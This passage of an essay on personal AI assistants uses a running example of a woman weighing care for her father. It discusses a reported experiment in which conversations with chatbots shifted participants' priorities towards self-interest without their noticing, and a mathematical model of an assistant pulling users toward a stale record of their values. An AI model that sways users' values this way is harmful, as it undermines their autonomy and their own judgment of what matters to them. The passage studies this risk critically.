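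The assistant can reduce these risks by collecting less information about Mara. It can book a train without modeling why she visits her father, and it needs the fuller record only when her reasons would change what it should do. Even then, she can tell it about a promise instead of letting it search ten years of messages, and she should be able to correct or delete what it has stored.

### Conversations that shift priorities

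Asking people about their values is less intrusive than inferring them from private messages, but the conversation can affect their answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas that set a person's own interests against ties to other people. In one, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a home two hours away. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

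For the second dilemma only, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with these readers, people who talked to a model shifted from social towards personal priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change was in self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, and their raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

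The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. The conversations also took longer than the reading, so extra thinking time might explain some of the effect. Because the researchers didn't score which course of action participants recommended, the study doesn't show that the shift changed anyone's advice.

Even a temporary shift matters if someone acts while it lasts. Suppose Mara discusses her decision with the assistant for ten minutes, and it then asks how much her career matters to her. Her answer may partly reflect the conversation, and in this experiment participants' priorities shifted towards the kind of consideration that would keep her at work. She might not notice, because participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how far their priorities shifted. The assistant would do better to ask before the discussion and again a few days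 later, and to treat a large difference between the answers as a sign that it doesn't yet know how much her career matters to her.

### Holding people to who they were

A good record of Mara's values will gradually go out of date, and an assistant that relies on it may slow her own changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this risk, which they call value lock-in, with a mathematical model. V stands for a person's values, M for her assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would suit her circumstances best. In the simplest case, they change as follows:

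dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls her towards its record with strength α, she adapts to her circumstances at rate w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. If E moves steadily at speed v, her values end up trailing behind it by a distance of

v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the default values from the simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she trails by 40v. Without any pull from the assistant, she would trail by 20v, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant updated five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag would fall to 24v.

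Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the combined error of the person and the assistant always grows as α increases. But the distance between Mara's values and the record settles at v/λ, however strong the pull is. In their model, people trust an assistant as long as its record resembles them. Mara could therefore go on trusting hers while both of them fell further behind her circumstances, because the assistant would still seem to know her well.

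This result is mathematical and uses no data on real users. It also assumes that the assistant draws people back towards its record. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α could also be seen as a type of AI influence. An assistant could follow Mara's values closely without pushing her to keep them, for instance by asking what she wants now instead of reminding her what she used to want.

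A more serious limitation for Mara's case is that the model counts any distance from the best-adapted values as a loss. Someone who keeps a promise after it has become a burden would look maladapted, and some of the lag in version A may likewise be loyalty. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that instrumental utility may not capture everything people value, and that resisting social processes can be morally necessary.

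The entries in an assistant's record should therefore expire in different ways. Mara's taste in music can change without notice. A year of caring may change how much her career matters to her, so the assistant should check that entry with her afterward. But a promise to her father doesn't lapse because her feelings have changed. If she once told the assistant, "I'd never put him in a home", it should ask whether she had promised her father this or was only describing how she felt that day. If she was describing a feeling, the assistant shouldn't quote it back to her two years later when she asks for a list of care homes.
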